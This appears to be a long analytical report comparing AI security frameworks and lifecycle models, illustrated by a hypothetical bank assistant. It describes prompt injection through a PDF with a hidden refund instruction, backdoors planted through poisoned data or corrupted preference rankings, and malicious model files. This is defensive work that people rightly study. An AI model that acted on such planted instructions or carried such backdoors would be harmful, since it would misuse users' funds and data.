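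Most ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK, but two are specific to AI. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, "AI Model Access" describes how much access an attacker has to a model, from querying a public service to holding the weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model offline and developing an attack against it. The bank can't detect preparation on someone else's computer, but it can make it harder by revealing less about its system.

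The database has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives the counts for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives those for November. CyberDefenders reports roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training body, also gives the total as 170, and lists 35 mitigations and 57 case studies.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
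|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 140 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | about 170 | 35 | 57 |

Some published counts of "techniques" include sub-techniques and others don't, so a rise from 101 to 170 could reflect a change in counting rather than new attacks. On a consistent count, the total rose by about half between September and May, while the number of mitigations rose by about a third.

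ATLAS's 57 case studies include exercises by researchers and security testers as well as attacks by criminals, so EC-Council's description of them as "real-world" needs some qualification. MITRE added a maturity rating in September 2025 to separate these kinds of evidence. MITRE ATLAS defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" if it has worked in an actual attack. Cunningham (2026), also of MITRE's centre, reports that users can now filter techniques by maturity. A small bank with one security engineer would probably do well to start with the realized ones.

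### Placing the tactics on the lifecycle

MITRE arranges tactics by the attacker's aims, so matching them to lifecycle stages takes some judgement. The table places them according to well-established techniques.

| Stage | Main tactics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Resource development, persistence | Publishing a poisoned dataset |
| Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning | Persistence, AI attack staging | Planting a backdoor in the weights |
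| Preference training | None specific to it | Corrupting the rankings of responses |
| Evaluation | None specific to it | Leaking test questions into training data |
| Packaging and distribution | Resource development, initial access | Posting a tampered model on a public hub |
| Compression | None specific to it | Hiding behaviour that appears only after quantisation |
| Deployment and operation | Most of the 16 | Prompt injection, theft of data, misuse of tools |
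| Updates | Initial access, persistence | Slipping a compromised component into a new version |
| Retirement | None specific to it | Claiming the abandoned name of a model |

An analyst could still record the examples from the four empty stages. Corrupted rankings are a form of poisoned training data, and a stranger who takes over a retired model's name is attacking the supply chain of anyone who still downloads it. But the analyst would have to think of the attack first. The bank's staff could read the whole list of tactics without finding a reminder to deal with the old name.

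These frameworks concentrate on deployment probably because outsiders can attack a running system far more easily than a training cluster, and their attempts leave evidence that someone can write up. By contrast, a developer may never discover that an evaluator corrupted its rankings, or may prefer not to publish the incident. A catalogue built from known attacks will therefore contain less about stages where attacks are hard to see, even if those attacks do more damage.

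### OWASP's lists and the ISO draft

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter than ATLAS. The 2025 edition ranks these risks:

1. Prompt injection
2. Disclosure of sensitive information
3. Supply chain
4. Data and model poisoning
5. Improper handling of output
6. Excessive agency
7. Leakage of the system prompt
8. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which RAG systems usually store documents)
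9. Misinformation
10. Unbounded consumption

A ranked list helps a team decide where to start. The order reflects the judgement of the project's contributors, not measured losses, so the second risk on the list may not matter more to the bank than the sixth. For an assistant that can issue refunds, first place may well belong to excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. A spending limit on the refund tool directly addresses that risk.

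Only the entries on the supply chain and poisoning are mainly about what happens before release. The poisoning entry covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the data used to make embeddings, which puts the original developer's web pages and the bank's document store under one heading. OWASP wrote the list for people who build applications, and most of them never pre-train a model. They can use it as a checklist for their own work, but a model developer would need something else. (OWASP has a separate top ten for agents.)

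The OWASP AI Exchange is a longer, openly edited guide that links threats to controls. It groups threats into those that arise through use of the system, those that arise during development, and conventional attacks on the running system. Its controls for data poisoning include checking data quality and training the model to tolerate some bad data. For threats through use, they include limiting what the model is allowed to do.

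This helps with the timing problem in NIST's taxonomy, because someone who looks up a threat also finds controls that may belong to an earlier stage. The development group is still broad. It includes stolen training data, poisoned data and tampered models, but doesn't separate the people who rank responses from those who write examples for supervised fine-tuning.

ISO/IEC 27090 would bring the same approach into the international standards system. It offers guidance on security threats to AI systems and ways to deal with them, and people from the AI Exchange contributed to it. In 2025 it became a draft international standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment before a final version. As guidance, it would help a company choose controls but would not by itself give an auditor requirements to certify against.

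### Do the catalogues neglect training and defence?

Critics complain that these catalogues group everything before release under "training" and offer too few defences against the attacks they describe. Cisco's *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes the broader criticism that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and OWASP's top tens each cover "only slices" of the problem.

The complaint about training is partly right, but NIST does recognise that training involves separate activities. Vassilev and colleagues reproduce a pipeline with steps for pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. They also cite poisoning attacks on instruction examples and human feedback, and note that developers may deliberately collect both from large numbers of people.

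But NIST's taxonomy merges these stages in practice, because it classifies the attacks together and offers much the same defences for them. For poisoned web data, it recommends that publishers release hashes of their datasets and that developers check their downloads against them. This check would catch someone who bought an expired domain and replaced its contents, but not a dishonest evaluator, because the evaluator's rankings would arrive unaltered. Filtering, the other main suggestion, might help, but the taxonomy doesn't explain how to filter rankings.

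All four catalogues include defences, so the complaint that these are missing is mostly wrong. A better criticism is that many of the defences are weak. Vassilev and colleagues say that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof available for some cryptography, and that developers adopt many defences because they seem to work in practice. For backdoors in downloaded models, they describe current proposals such as searching the model's internal features or watching for triggers while it runs. They also advise treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that bad output can do limited harm. The bank can follow that advice today because it doesn't depend on finding backdoors reliably.

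Supporters can reply that ATLAS was never meant to be a guide to building a model. ATT&CK, the framework it is based on, is a tool for threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders that automatic alarms have missed. Threat hunters need to know how attackers behave and have little use for a section on preference training.

That is a good defence of the tactics, but it understates the value of the mitigations. At least nine of the 26 mitigations in the September 2025 release apply before a system goes live. They include cleaning training data, recording where datasets came from, making models harder to attack, validating them, signing code, verifying files and keeping an inventory of components. None of these is threat hunting, and a developer could build a respectable part of a security programme from the list.

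MITRE has also labelled mitigations with six lifecycle stages: business and data understanding, data preparation, model engineering, model evaluation, deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. This is more detailed than NIST's division between training and deployment, and it includes a stage for evaluation, which the tactics don't. But the stages come from an older outline of a machine-learning project. Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training all fall under "model engineering", and there is no stage for retiring the system.

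## Frameworks organised by component and by who is responsible

MITRE labels each mitigation with a lifecycle stage, but companies rarely put anyone in charge of a stage. The bank has a team for its databases, another for its servers and a contract with each supplier, but nobody there runs pre-training. Some frameworks are therefore organised by the parts of a system, such as datasets, weights, servers and applications, and set out who controls each one.

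The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wants companies to assign an owner to each component of an AI system before an incident occurs. Its paper *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) draws on experience with ordinary software, for which most organisations have spent years settling who owns the network, who owns the application and who calls the supplier when something breaks. According to the paper, AI has complicated those arrangements. After an incident, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model.

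A list of components also lets buyers ignore advice they can't use. Many companies call a model that runs on someone else's servers and never hold its weights, so they can skip the parts on training and storage and go straight to those on their own application.

### Google's Secure AI Framework

Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides AI development into four areas and 12 components. Google's *Controls* lists 24 safeguards and who can implement each. "Model creators" train or develop models for themselves or others, while "model consumers" use models to build products. The table shows how many safeguards each group can implement.

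| Area | Components | Creators only | Both | Consumers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources; filtering and processing; training data | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Infrastructure | Frameworks and code; training, tuning and evaluation; storage; serving | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Model | The model; input handling; output handling | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Application | Applications; agents | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Assurance | All | 0 | 4 | 0 |
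| Governance | All | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 15 | 6 |

The four infrastructure controls apply to consumers only if they store models. A company that calls a remote model can therefore set aside those four and the three controls on training data, a total of seven out of 24.

The bank can't set any aside, because it stores its own copy of the weights and, having fine-tuned the model, is a creator as well as a consumer. Google describes tuning an existing model as something many creators do, so the label depends on what a company does, not on whether it considers itself an AI developer. A bank that had never trained a model from scratch could easily miss this and skip the controls on training data, even though its old customer chats are now training data.

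Google's *Risks* applies the same split to 15 risks. It assigns four to creators alone: data poisoning, unauthorised training data, model source tampering and excessive data handling. It assigns five to consumers alone: denial of service, reverse engineering of the model, insecure integrated components, insecure output and rogue actions. The two groups share the other six: model theft, tampering with the model's deployment, prompt injection, evasion, disclosure of sensitive data and inference of sensitive facts about people.

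SAIF 2.0 kept this structure. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) describes it as adding guidance on the risks and controls for agents.

### One risk across the map

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* marks where each risk enters ("introduced"), where someone can notice it or run into it ("exposed"), and where an organisation can reduce it ("mitigated").

In model source tampering, for example, an attacker alters a model's code, its weights or the outside software it depends on. A developer introduces the risk by leaving any of these unprotected against insiders or supply-chain attacks. Google's example is an attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The attackers used dependency confusion, publishing a malicious package under the name of one used in the build process so that the malicious package is installed instead.

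Where the risk is exposed depends on how soon someone notices the tampering. If a developer finds it at its source, the risk is exposed in the frameworks and code. Otherwise, it is exposed later in the model, when the model behaves oddly in use. The bank could reject a bad download if the tampering is caught early, but might otherwise find itself investigating strange refunds six months later.

To reduce the risk, Google recommends access controls, integrity checks on code and weights, an inventory of models, and tools that are secure by default. All of these work best before anyone uses the model. Google also warns that backdoors in the definition of the network's architecture can survive full retraining as well as fine-tuning.

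The map thus shows much about timing without naming any stages. It also shows that sensitive data leaks during use, but Google's mitigations begin with removing or labelling the data before training. A bank that relied on NIST's "deployment" label for membership inference could miss those earlier steps.

Google is less clear about who should act. *Risks* assigns the risk of model source tampering to creators alone, but *Controls* maps four safeguards to that risk and offers all four to consumers who store models. The approach in *Controls* is better because a company that downloads a model and runs it unchanged is a consumer, and only that company can check the file it received.

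### CoSAI adds stages to the map

Google donated SAIF data to CoSAI in September 2025, and the data became the CoSAI Risk Map (CoSAI, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). Two months later, CoSAI (2025) documented lifecycle tags for the 15 risks. The eight possible tags are planning, data preparation, model training, development (of the application), evaluation, deployment, runtime and maintenance. The table compares the tags for three risks with Google's original entries.

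| Risk | Introduced | Exposed | Mitigated | CoSAI's tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before collection, in processing, training or storage | Data processing, training, or the model's behaviour | Data cleaning, access controls, integrity checks | Data preparation, model training, maintenance |
| Model source tampering | Unprotected code, frameworks or weights | Code, or the model's behaviour | Access controls, integrity checks, inventory, secure tools | Development, model training, deployment |
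| Prompt injection | Inherent in the model | Input handling and the model | Filtering of inputs and outputs; training, tuning and evaluation | Runtime |

The tags sometimes add information. For example, CoSAI gave data poisoning the maintenance tag because the risk returns whenever a developer retrains a model, as the bank does every month.

They can also lose information. CoSAI's notes tag prompt injection with runtime in one place and with evaluation and runtime in another. Neither set of tags includes training, so someone who filtered the risks by "model training" would not find prompt injection, even though Google lists training among the ways to make a model more resistant to it.

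The stages are broad. "Model training" includes fine-tuning and optimisation, so the people who rank responses get the same tag as the engineers who run pre-training. There is no tag for retiring a system. CoSAI calls the assignments a best effort and invites corrections, so these problems should be fairly easy to fix.

### One accountable party for each component

Cloud providers have long published shared-responsibility tables that show which security tasks the provider handles and which the customer must do. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, approved in May 2026, extends the idea to AI. It has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It also defines eight roles, called personas, including data providers, application developers and the companies that serve models.

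CoSAI's main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI uses the RACI scheme from project management, in which the "responsible" party does the work, the "accountable" party answers for the result, and others are "consulted" or "informed". The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, also uses RACI in its guidance on AI responsibilities, which covers data protection, model security and vulnerability management.

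CoSAI applies the principle to a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for how susceptible the base model is to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for isolating customers from one another. The application developer is responsible for guardrails and for limiting what data the chatbot can access, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying that data and having an incident plan. Dividing responsibility this way is more useful than asking whose fault the leak was, since each party probably could have done something about it.

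Who is responsible depends on how a company buys its AI. The table shows whom CoSAI holds accountable for different kinds of text that reach a model, with the bank as the customer.

| Text | Bank runs the model on rented machines | Bank builds on a managed platform | Bank buys a finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| System prompt | Bank | Bank | Application developer |
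| Retrieved documents | Bank | Shared | Application developer |
| Instructions for calling tools | Bank | Agent provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The entry "shared" breaks CoSAI's own rule. This matters because the entry covers retrieved documents, including the merchant's PDF with the hidden refund instruction. If the bank used a managed platform, neither the bank nor the platform provider would clearly be responsible for that file. CoSAI could reply that companies should divide a shared component further, perhaps making the provider responsible for the retrieval software and the bank responsible for what it lets into the document store. That seems right, but the bank would have to negotiate the split itself.

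Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. In one table, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for doing it. This makes sense when the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, but not for the bank, which tuned an open-weight model whose developer may not know the bank exists. Elsewhere, CoSAI says a customer running its own model is accountable for all AI-specific security and safety, which fits the bank much better and is closer to ETSI's approach.

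CoSAI also lists the minimum evidence a buyer should require from a model provider: model cards (summaries of a model's origin, tests and intended use), documentation of training data, bias evaluations, red-team results and an inventory of software components. A large customer could require these by contract. If the bank downloads a model, it gets only what the developer chose to publish, and if that isn't enough, it can only choose another model.

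The framework sets no penalties for a party that fails in its duties. CoSAI leaves those to contracts, regulators and the courts, which may disregard how a company has divided up the work. One of its examples is an airline that a Canadian court ordered to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares.

### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST has two unfinished projects that start from security work organisations already do. One, the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, or IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. That framework groups security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile adapts these outcomes to a particular field, so a bank that already reports its security under the six functions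 could add AI without adopting a new structure.

The three focus areas of NIST's profile are protecting AI systems ("secure"), using AI for cybersecurity ("defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("thwart"). This breadth suits a head of security who has to deal with all three, but it leaves less room for detail on how to protect a model.

NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. It held three online working sessions in April and May 2026 on the profile's contents, technical detail and usability. In mid-November, NIST's project page, now named *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

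The other project should eventually be more specific. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay is a selection from it, adjusted for a particular technology or setting. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays:

- adapting and using a generative assistant or language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
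- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

NIST divides its overlays by what an organisation does with AI, much as Google separates creators from consumers, but with more categories. The bank would need at least three overlays, one each for its assistant, its fraud model and the agent that issues refunds. It might also need the overlay for developers, depending on whether NIST counts adapting a model as developing one.

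None of the five overlays is ready. In 2025, NIST planned to publish a first draft overlay for comment early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began that October. It released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. The fiscal year has since ended, and the project page still lists only that outline and the original concept paper. The most developed material therefore covers the bank's old fraud model. For the assistant, whose risks are less familiar, NIST has published only a brief mention in a plan.

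The AI Defense Matrix is a grid with classes of asset along one side and security functions along the other. A company can write in each cell which team or product it relies on. The empty cells are a quick way to find gaps, such as a model that someone protects but nobody monitors. The security functions suggest the order of an incident, because a company tries to protect a system before it has to detect an attack or recover from one. They do not correspond to stages of the system's lifecycle, since an incident could happen at any point in it.

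### Does SAIF omit retirement?

None of the 24 current controls in Google's SAIF covers taking a model or system out of service, which is a serious gap in a framework that Curry and Beanish describe as securing AI systems "throughout their lifecycles". The bank could follow every control without revoking the assistant's old access keys or protecting the name of a model it had published.

But SAIF does cover some of what a retired system leaves behind. One of its risks, excessive data handling, includes keeping user data longer than policies allow. To address this, Google recommends automated archiving and deletion, along with alerts about models trained on outdated data. Curry and Beanish point to cloud features that delete data once it reaches a set age. These would delete the bank's old chat logs even if nobody retired the assistant properly.

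Google's definition of user data also includes "models derived from such data". If this is read literally, the limit on retention also applies to the bank's fine-tuned weights, which it derived from customer chats. However, the limit appears in the description of a risk, and the matching control mentions only prompts and logs as examples. So although SAIF omits retirement as an activity, it partly covers the data and arguably the weights.

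CoSAI's newer framework lists duties for eight roles, but none of those duties covers withdrawing a model either. A company could assign all of them and still have nobody responsible for shutting the system down.

### Order, handover and time

Google's map puts training, tuning and evaluation in one component, so it can't show whether a company did them in a sensible order. Google explains that evaluation happens both during and after training, but the map has no separate place for compression. A bank that tests its model before quantising it would fill in the map in the same way as one that correctly tests it afterwards.

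Handovers are also hard to see in these frameworks, which tend to leave no single party accountable when model weights change hands. Google's storage component includes both the developer's own checkpoints and the copy on a public hub. Google expects creators, and consumers who store models, to protect the integrity of their files, but it doesn't assign anyone to compare the two copies when a file moves from one place to the other. CoSAI says that provider and customer share responsibility at the boundary of what the provider supplies.

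A component's risks can change while its owner stays the same. Suppose the bank's document store held only the bank's own policies when the assistant launched, and a year later someone started adding PDFs from merchants. The same team is still in charge of the store, but outsiders can now supply text to the model. CoSAI's implementation plan includes regular reviews of the boundaries between a company and its suppliers. The bank would catch the change in one of these reviews only if someone thought to ask what had been added to the store since the last one.

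## Dividing the lifecycle where attackers, artefacts or access change

When merchants' PDFs began to arrive in the bank's document store, its owner stayed the same, but new people could put text in front of the model. Batzolis and colleagues think a system's lifecycle should be divided at changes like this one. In their August 2026 paper, they argue that most frameworks base their stages on engineering workflow or the logic of regulation, and that both hide differences between attacks. For example, engineers may think of fine-tuning as one job because it runs on the same machines with similar code, but an attacker has several ways to interfere with it because different people prepare the material for each part.

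Under this rule, a new stage begins when the threat actors, the artefacts or the access model change enough to alter the security concerns. The threat actors are those who can reach an activity, the artefacts are what the activity exposes, and the access model covers how people reach those artefacts and with what privileges. Activities that are similar in all three respects belong in the same stage.

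Batzolis and colleagues sort threat actors into four classes:

- External adversaries have no legitimate access and work indirectly, for example by poisoning web pages that a developer will collect.
- Insiders, such as annotators and the people who rank responses, have privileged access to the material they corrupt.
- Supply-chain intermediaries control artefacts on their way from developer to user. Some run infrastructure such as a model hub, and others maintain software libraries.
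- End users have valid accounts and work through the normal interface, where they may try prompt injection or manipulate an agent.

The paper puts end users in their own class because they are already past the controls that keep outsiders away. It pairs them with defences such as input validation, output filtering and limits on permissions, and external adversaries with perimeter and supply-chain controls. The merchant who hid a refund instruction in a PDF doesn't fit this scheme. The merchant counts as an external adversary because they have no account with the assistant, but the bank's best defence is a spending limit on the refund tool, which is a limit on permissions.

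### Thirty-two stages and thirteen additions

The model has four sequential layers. A 12-part operational pillar and a nine-part governance pillar run alongside them. The table lists all 32 stages and separates the 13 that the paper adds from those that refine familiar categories.

| Layer | Refined from existing categories | Added as separate stages |
|---|---|---|
| Data (6) | Sourcing, preprocessing, versioning | Annotation, synthetic data, provenance and integrity |
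| Model (9) | Acquisition, pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, evaluation, packaging | Preference training, optimisation, signing, red teaming |
| Distribution (5) | Registry, distribution, dependencies | Updates, AI bill of materials |
| Application (12) | Serving, inference, orchestration, vector store, retrieval, monitoring, output filtering, feedback collection | Multi-model systems, input validation, agency and permission control, decommissioning |

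"Optimisation" here means changing a finished model by compressing it or merging its weights with another model's. "Alignment" is the paper's term for preference training. An AI bill of materials lists a model's components and where they came from.

Batzolis and colleagues give a reason for each addition:

| Added stage | Why it is separate |
|---|---|
| Annotation | People do the labelling, so they can corrupt labels or see private data in ways that automated steps don't allow |
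| Synthetic data | Models trained repeatedly on model output can deteriorate, and their biases can grow |
| Provenance and integrity | Attackers can falsify records to disguise poisoned data, and very detailed records can reveal a developer's infrastructure |
| Preference training | Corrupted rankings or reward models can plant backdoors and weaken later safety measures |
| Optimisation | Compression can bring out hidden behaviour, and merging can spread a backdoor from one model to another |
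| Signing | Anyone who obtains the signing key can vouch for a tampered model |
| Red teaming | It measures resistance to attack instead of ability, and attackers can misuse its findings |
| Updates | They arrive automatically through channels the recipient already trusts |
| AI bill of materials | Attackers can forge the inventory or use its details to choose targets |
| Multi-model systems | One customer's text can leak to another through shared temporary storage, and malicious prompts can spread between agents |
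| Input validation | Attackers can disguise text to get past a filter, or probe the filter to learn its rules |
| Agency and permission control | Broad permissions invite misuse, and several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one |
| Decommissioning | Old weights, access keys and model names remain open to misuse |

According to the paper, four of the 13 (annotation, synthetic data, preference training and optimisation) were previously part of broader stages. Another three (multi-model systems, input validation, and agency and permission control) reflect newer kinds of system. The paper describes the remaining six as activities that earlier frameworks omitted entirely.

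That last claim is too strong. ETSI covers the sources of training data, revised models and decommissioning, and Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge the last of these in their own comparison of frameworks. NCSC and CISA recommend hashes or signatures, and CoSAI tells buyers to ask for red-team results and component inventories. So each of the six appears somewhere in the coarser frameworks, though rarely as a stage of its own. Elsewhere, Batzolis and colleagues say more cautiously that practitioners already recognised several of these activities and that the paper's contribution is to analyse each one separately.

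### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

The paper examines one boundary in detail, between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, the likely attackers are the people who curate the data, who can slip malicious instructions into the examples. In preference training, the threat comes from the evaluators who rank responses and the people who train the reward model. They can corrupt the rankings or put a backdoor in the reward model.

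Suppose a developer discovers that its model stops following its safety rules whenever a certain odd phrase appears. If the cause is a supervised example, an investigator has a fair chance of finding it by searching the dataset for the phrase, because the bad response will appear with it. Corrupted rankings are harder to find this way, because every response may look ordinary and only their ranking is wrong. The investigator could compare evaluators and also test whether the reward model gives unusually high scores to text containing the phrase.

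If a framework has a single "fine-tuning" stage, a reviewer could check all the examples and approve the stage without looking at any rankings. ETSI's broad phases and CoSAI's "model training" tag both allow this mistake. This is a good argument for putting examples and rankings in separate stages.

The boundary between curation and evaluation is less convincing as a demonstration of the rule. Batzolis and colleagues write that the people, artefacts and access all differ between the two activities, but they explain only how the people and artefacts differ. The access looks much the same, since curators and evaluators can both change the data they work on. Both groups also belong to the same class of threat actor, insiders. An analyst who used only the four threat-actor classes would have to justify the boundary by the difference in artefacts.

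### Three attacks placed on the model

The paper maps three kinds of attack to the finer stages to show what those stages add. It calls these "incident mappings", although none describes a particular incident.

The first concerns malicious files on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models. Batzolis and colleagues place these attacks across packaging, signing, the registry and distribution, and argue that a two-phase framework would hide which trust boundary failed. They cite *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024), which examined 4,023 of the hub's most downloaded repositories as of March 2024. It found 22,834 model files, 59% of them in formats that can let hidden code run on the computer of whoever opens the file. Casey and colleagues also planted harmless test code in private copies of 96% of the 10,528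 files their method could handle.

Malicious files were much rarer. Casey and colleagues opened 12,973 files under observation and found 14. Nine of these would have given an outsider control of the computer, and the other five did little and look like experiments. The study shows that the weakness was widespread, but not how many people, if any, the 14 files harmed.

The finer stages help show which defences work against which attacks. If a stranger uploads a malicious model under a new account, the stranger can also sign it, and the signature will be valid, so checking signatures alone won't protect a bank that downloads the model. The useful defences are a safer file format, which belongs to packaging, and a scan by the hub, which belongs to the registry. In 2024 the hub's scanner flagged only 38% of the files in unsafe formats, mainly because it covered just one family of formats. If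 someone instead alters a genuine model on its way to the bank, the signature is the defence that matters.

The second mapping places reward-model poisoning, which researchers have demonstrated, in the preference-training stage. The argument for separating it is the same as in the worked example.

For the third, Batzolis and colleagues assign the abuse of agents' tools to "agency and permission control", which they say no other framework in their review treats as a separate stage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also give tools and agents their own stage, but their survey, published two months earlier, was not part of that review.

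The paper presents its examples as "illustrative mappings, not as empirical validation of the model". The caution is justified because almost any scheme with enough headings will have a place for a given attack. A better test would have two security teams assess the same system, one using 32 lifecycle stages and the other using five, and count the real weaknesses each team finds. The paper reports no such trial, though it lists validation by practitioners as future work.

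### Eight stages and nineteen steps

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also describe their stages as both security boundaries and steps in time, and they consider what each attacker can reach. But they use only eight stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance.

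Foundjem and colleagues' December 2025 paper has a longer list, with 19 steps. They compiled it from established process models, including two ISO/IEC standards, and from current practice. It begins with defining the problem and ends with archiving and decommissioning.

| Activity | 32 stages (August 2026) | 8 stages (June 2026) | 19 steps (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling data | Own stage | Part of wider stages | Own step |
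| Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | Separate | Together | Separate |
| Compressing the model | Own stage, with merging | No stage | No step |
| Red teaming | Own stage | A defence, not a stage | Own step |
| Retrieving documents | Two stages | One stage, with saved memory | Shares a step with tools and agents |
| Tools and agents | Own stage for permissions | Own stage | Shares a step with retrieval |
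| Incident response and rollback | In the governance pillar | Part of deployment and maintenance | Own step |
| Decommissioning | Own stage | No stage | Own step |

The 19 steps that Foundjem and colleagues published eight months before the 32-stage model already separate labelling, preference training, red teaming and decommissioning. These four boundaries were therefore not new in August 2026, although the reasons for them may have been. Dividing the lifecycle by ordinary engineering workflow can evidently produce several of the same boundaries, which weakens the argument that workflow hides them.

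Foundjem and colleagues reduced the 19 steps to five phases when they placed threats on the lifecycle: data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning, preference training, and deployment. Their 93 threats would have averaged about five per step across 19 steps, too few to compare usefully. The five phases leave out red teaming and decommissioning but keep preference training as its own phase, which is some independent support for separating it from supervised fine-tuning.

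The eight-stage scheme puts those two activities under one heading but preserves some of the distinction by listing poisoned instruction data and unsafe preference data as separate weaknesses. The omission of retirement is more serious because nothing else in the text covers it. The survey mentions revoking a compromised model, but only as a response to an incident.

The shorter list covers saved memory more explicitly than the longer one. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include memory in the name of a stage and explain that one malicious entry can affect later sessions or leak from one user to another. None of the 32 stages in the longer list is named for memory, although an assistant's memory has its own artefact and attackers.

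Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also offer a way to decide what to deal with first, which the 32-stage model lacks. They express the risk of a deployed system as

R = f(E, F, I, D, O),

where E is exposure (how many users, documents and tools can reach the system), F is how feasible an attack is, I is its impact, D is the maturity of the defences, and O is how well the company could reconstruct events afterwards. They don't specify the function f, so nobody can calculate R, and the formula is really a checklist. It still gives sensible results. They rate a public chatbot without tools as a medium priority and an agent that handles email as a high one, even if both run on the same model. By that reasoning, the bank should work on the refund tool before it worries about most of its other stages.

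### Where known flaws cluster

Real vulnerabilities might show which stages deserve separate treatment. The largest study of this kind that the 32-stage paper cites is *SoK*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They collected 4,157 vulnerability reports on 567 popular open-source projects related to language models, using public databases, a bug-bounty platform and security companies. After removing duplicates, older reports and irrelevant ones, they read the remaining 597 by hand and kept 529, from 75 projects, all reported between January 2023 and October 2024. They assigned each flaw to one of 13 stages according to the kind of software it affected.

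| Layer | Flaws | Share | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 266 | 50.3% | Front-end applications 210, orchestration 33, gateways 10, RAG 9, plugins and tools 4 |
| Model | 226 | 42.7% | Logging and LLMOps 124, training frameworks 67, serving 21, quantisation 7, inference 7 |
| Data | 37 | 7.0% | Data indexing 21, vector databases 8, data pipelines 8 |

Almost two-thirds of the flaws are in two stages, front-end applications and the tools for logging and LLMOps (running language models). The "data" layer consists largely of software for storing and searching documents, which the bank would use after launch. Only data pipelines, training frameworks and quantisation clearly belong to the making of a model before launch, and together they account for 82 flaws, or 15.5%.

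On the face of it, this is evidence against dividing the upstream stages more finely. Batzolis and colleagues put 15 of their 32 stages, and seven of their 13 additions, in the data and model layers.

But the study can't settle the matter either way, because its 529 entries are mostly ordinary software bugs, such as programs that let an attacker read files outside the intended folder. Wang and colleagues trace only 28 of the entries to excessive trust in a model's output. A dishonest evaluator who corrupts rankings and someone who plants false text on a web page aren't exploiting software bugs, so neither attack would normally get an entry in a vulnerability database. We can therefore learn little about poisoning from a low count for the early stages.

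The counts also depend on where people look. Of the 597 reports that Wang and colleagues read by hand, 397 came from the bug-bounty platform, which pays researchers to examine particular open-source projects. Four projects account for 178 of the 529 flaws, about a third. The sample does not include the internal tools of a large developer, where most of the training happens.

The number of flaws in a stage also doesn't show how far each one spreads. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) traced 180 known vulnerabilities through software packages that depend on one another. On average, a flaw affected about eight packages at the first level of dependency and about 238 at the third. One critical flaw in a widely used library for loading models reached 1,336 packages further down, but it would count only once in a table of stages, the same as a bug in a little-used chat window.

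In a later version of their study, Wang and colleagues searched the internet for services running the affected software and found 63,243 that responded. Of these, 45.6% had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. More than a third of the pairings of a service with a flaw put model files at risk. So an attacker can damage a model-layer artefact through a bug in the software that serves it, and a company that filed the bug under "application" might not think to check its weights afterwards.

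The study reveals a gap in the 32-stage model. Front-end applications had 210 flaws, far more than any other stage, but they have no stage of their own and would presumably go under serving or inference. The model's rule for dividing stages arguably justifies separating them, since a web interface is a different artefact from a model server and has its own weaknesses. Plugins and tools had only four flaws in the same data, yet the stage for controlling them is one of the 13 additions. Adding it may still be right, because agents have spread since October 2024 and the count is out of date.

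### The cost of 53 units

The 32 stages, 12 operational parts and nine governance categories make 53 units. Batzolis and colleagues name complexity as the model's most fundamental limitation. At half a day per unit, a quarterly review would take one person at the bank more than five working weeks.

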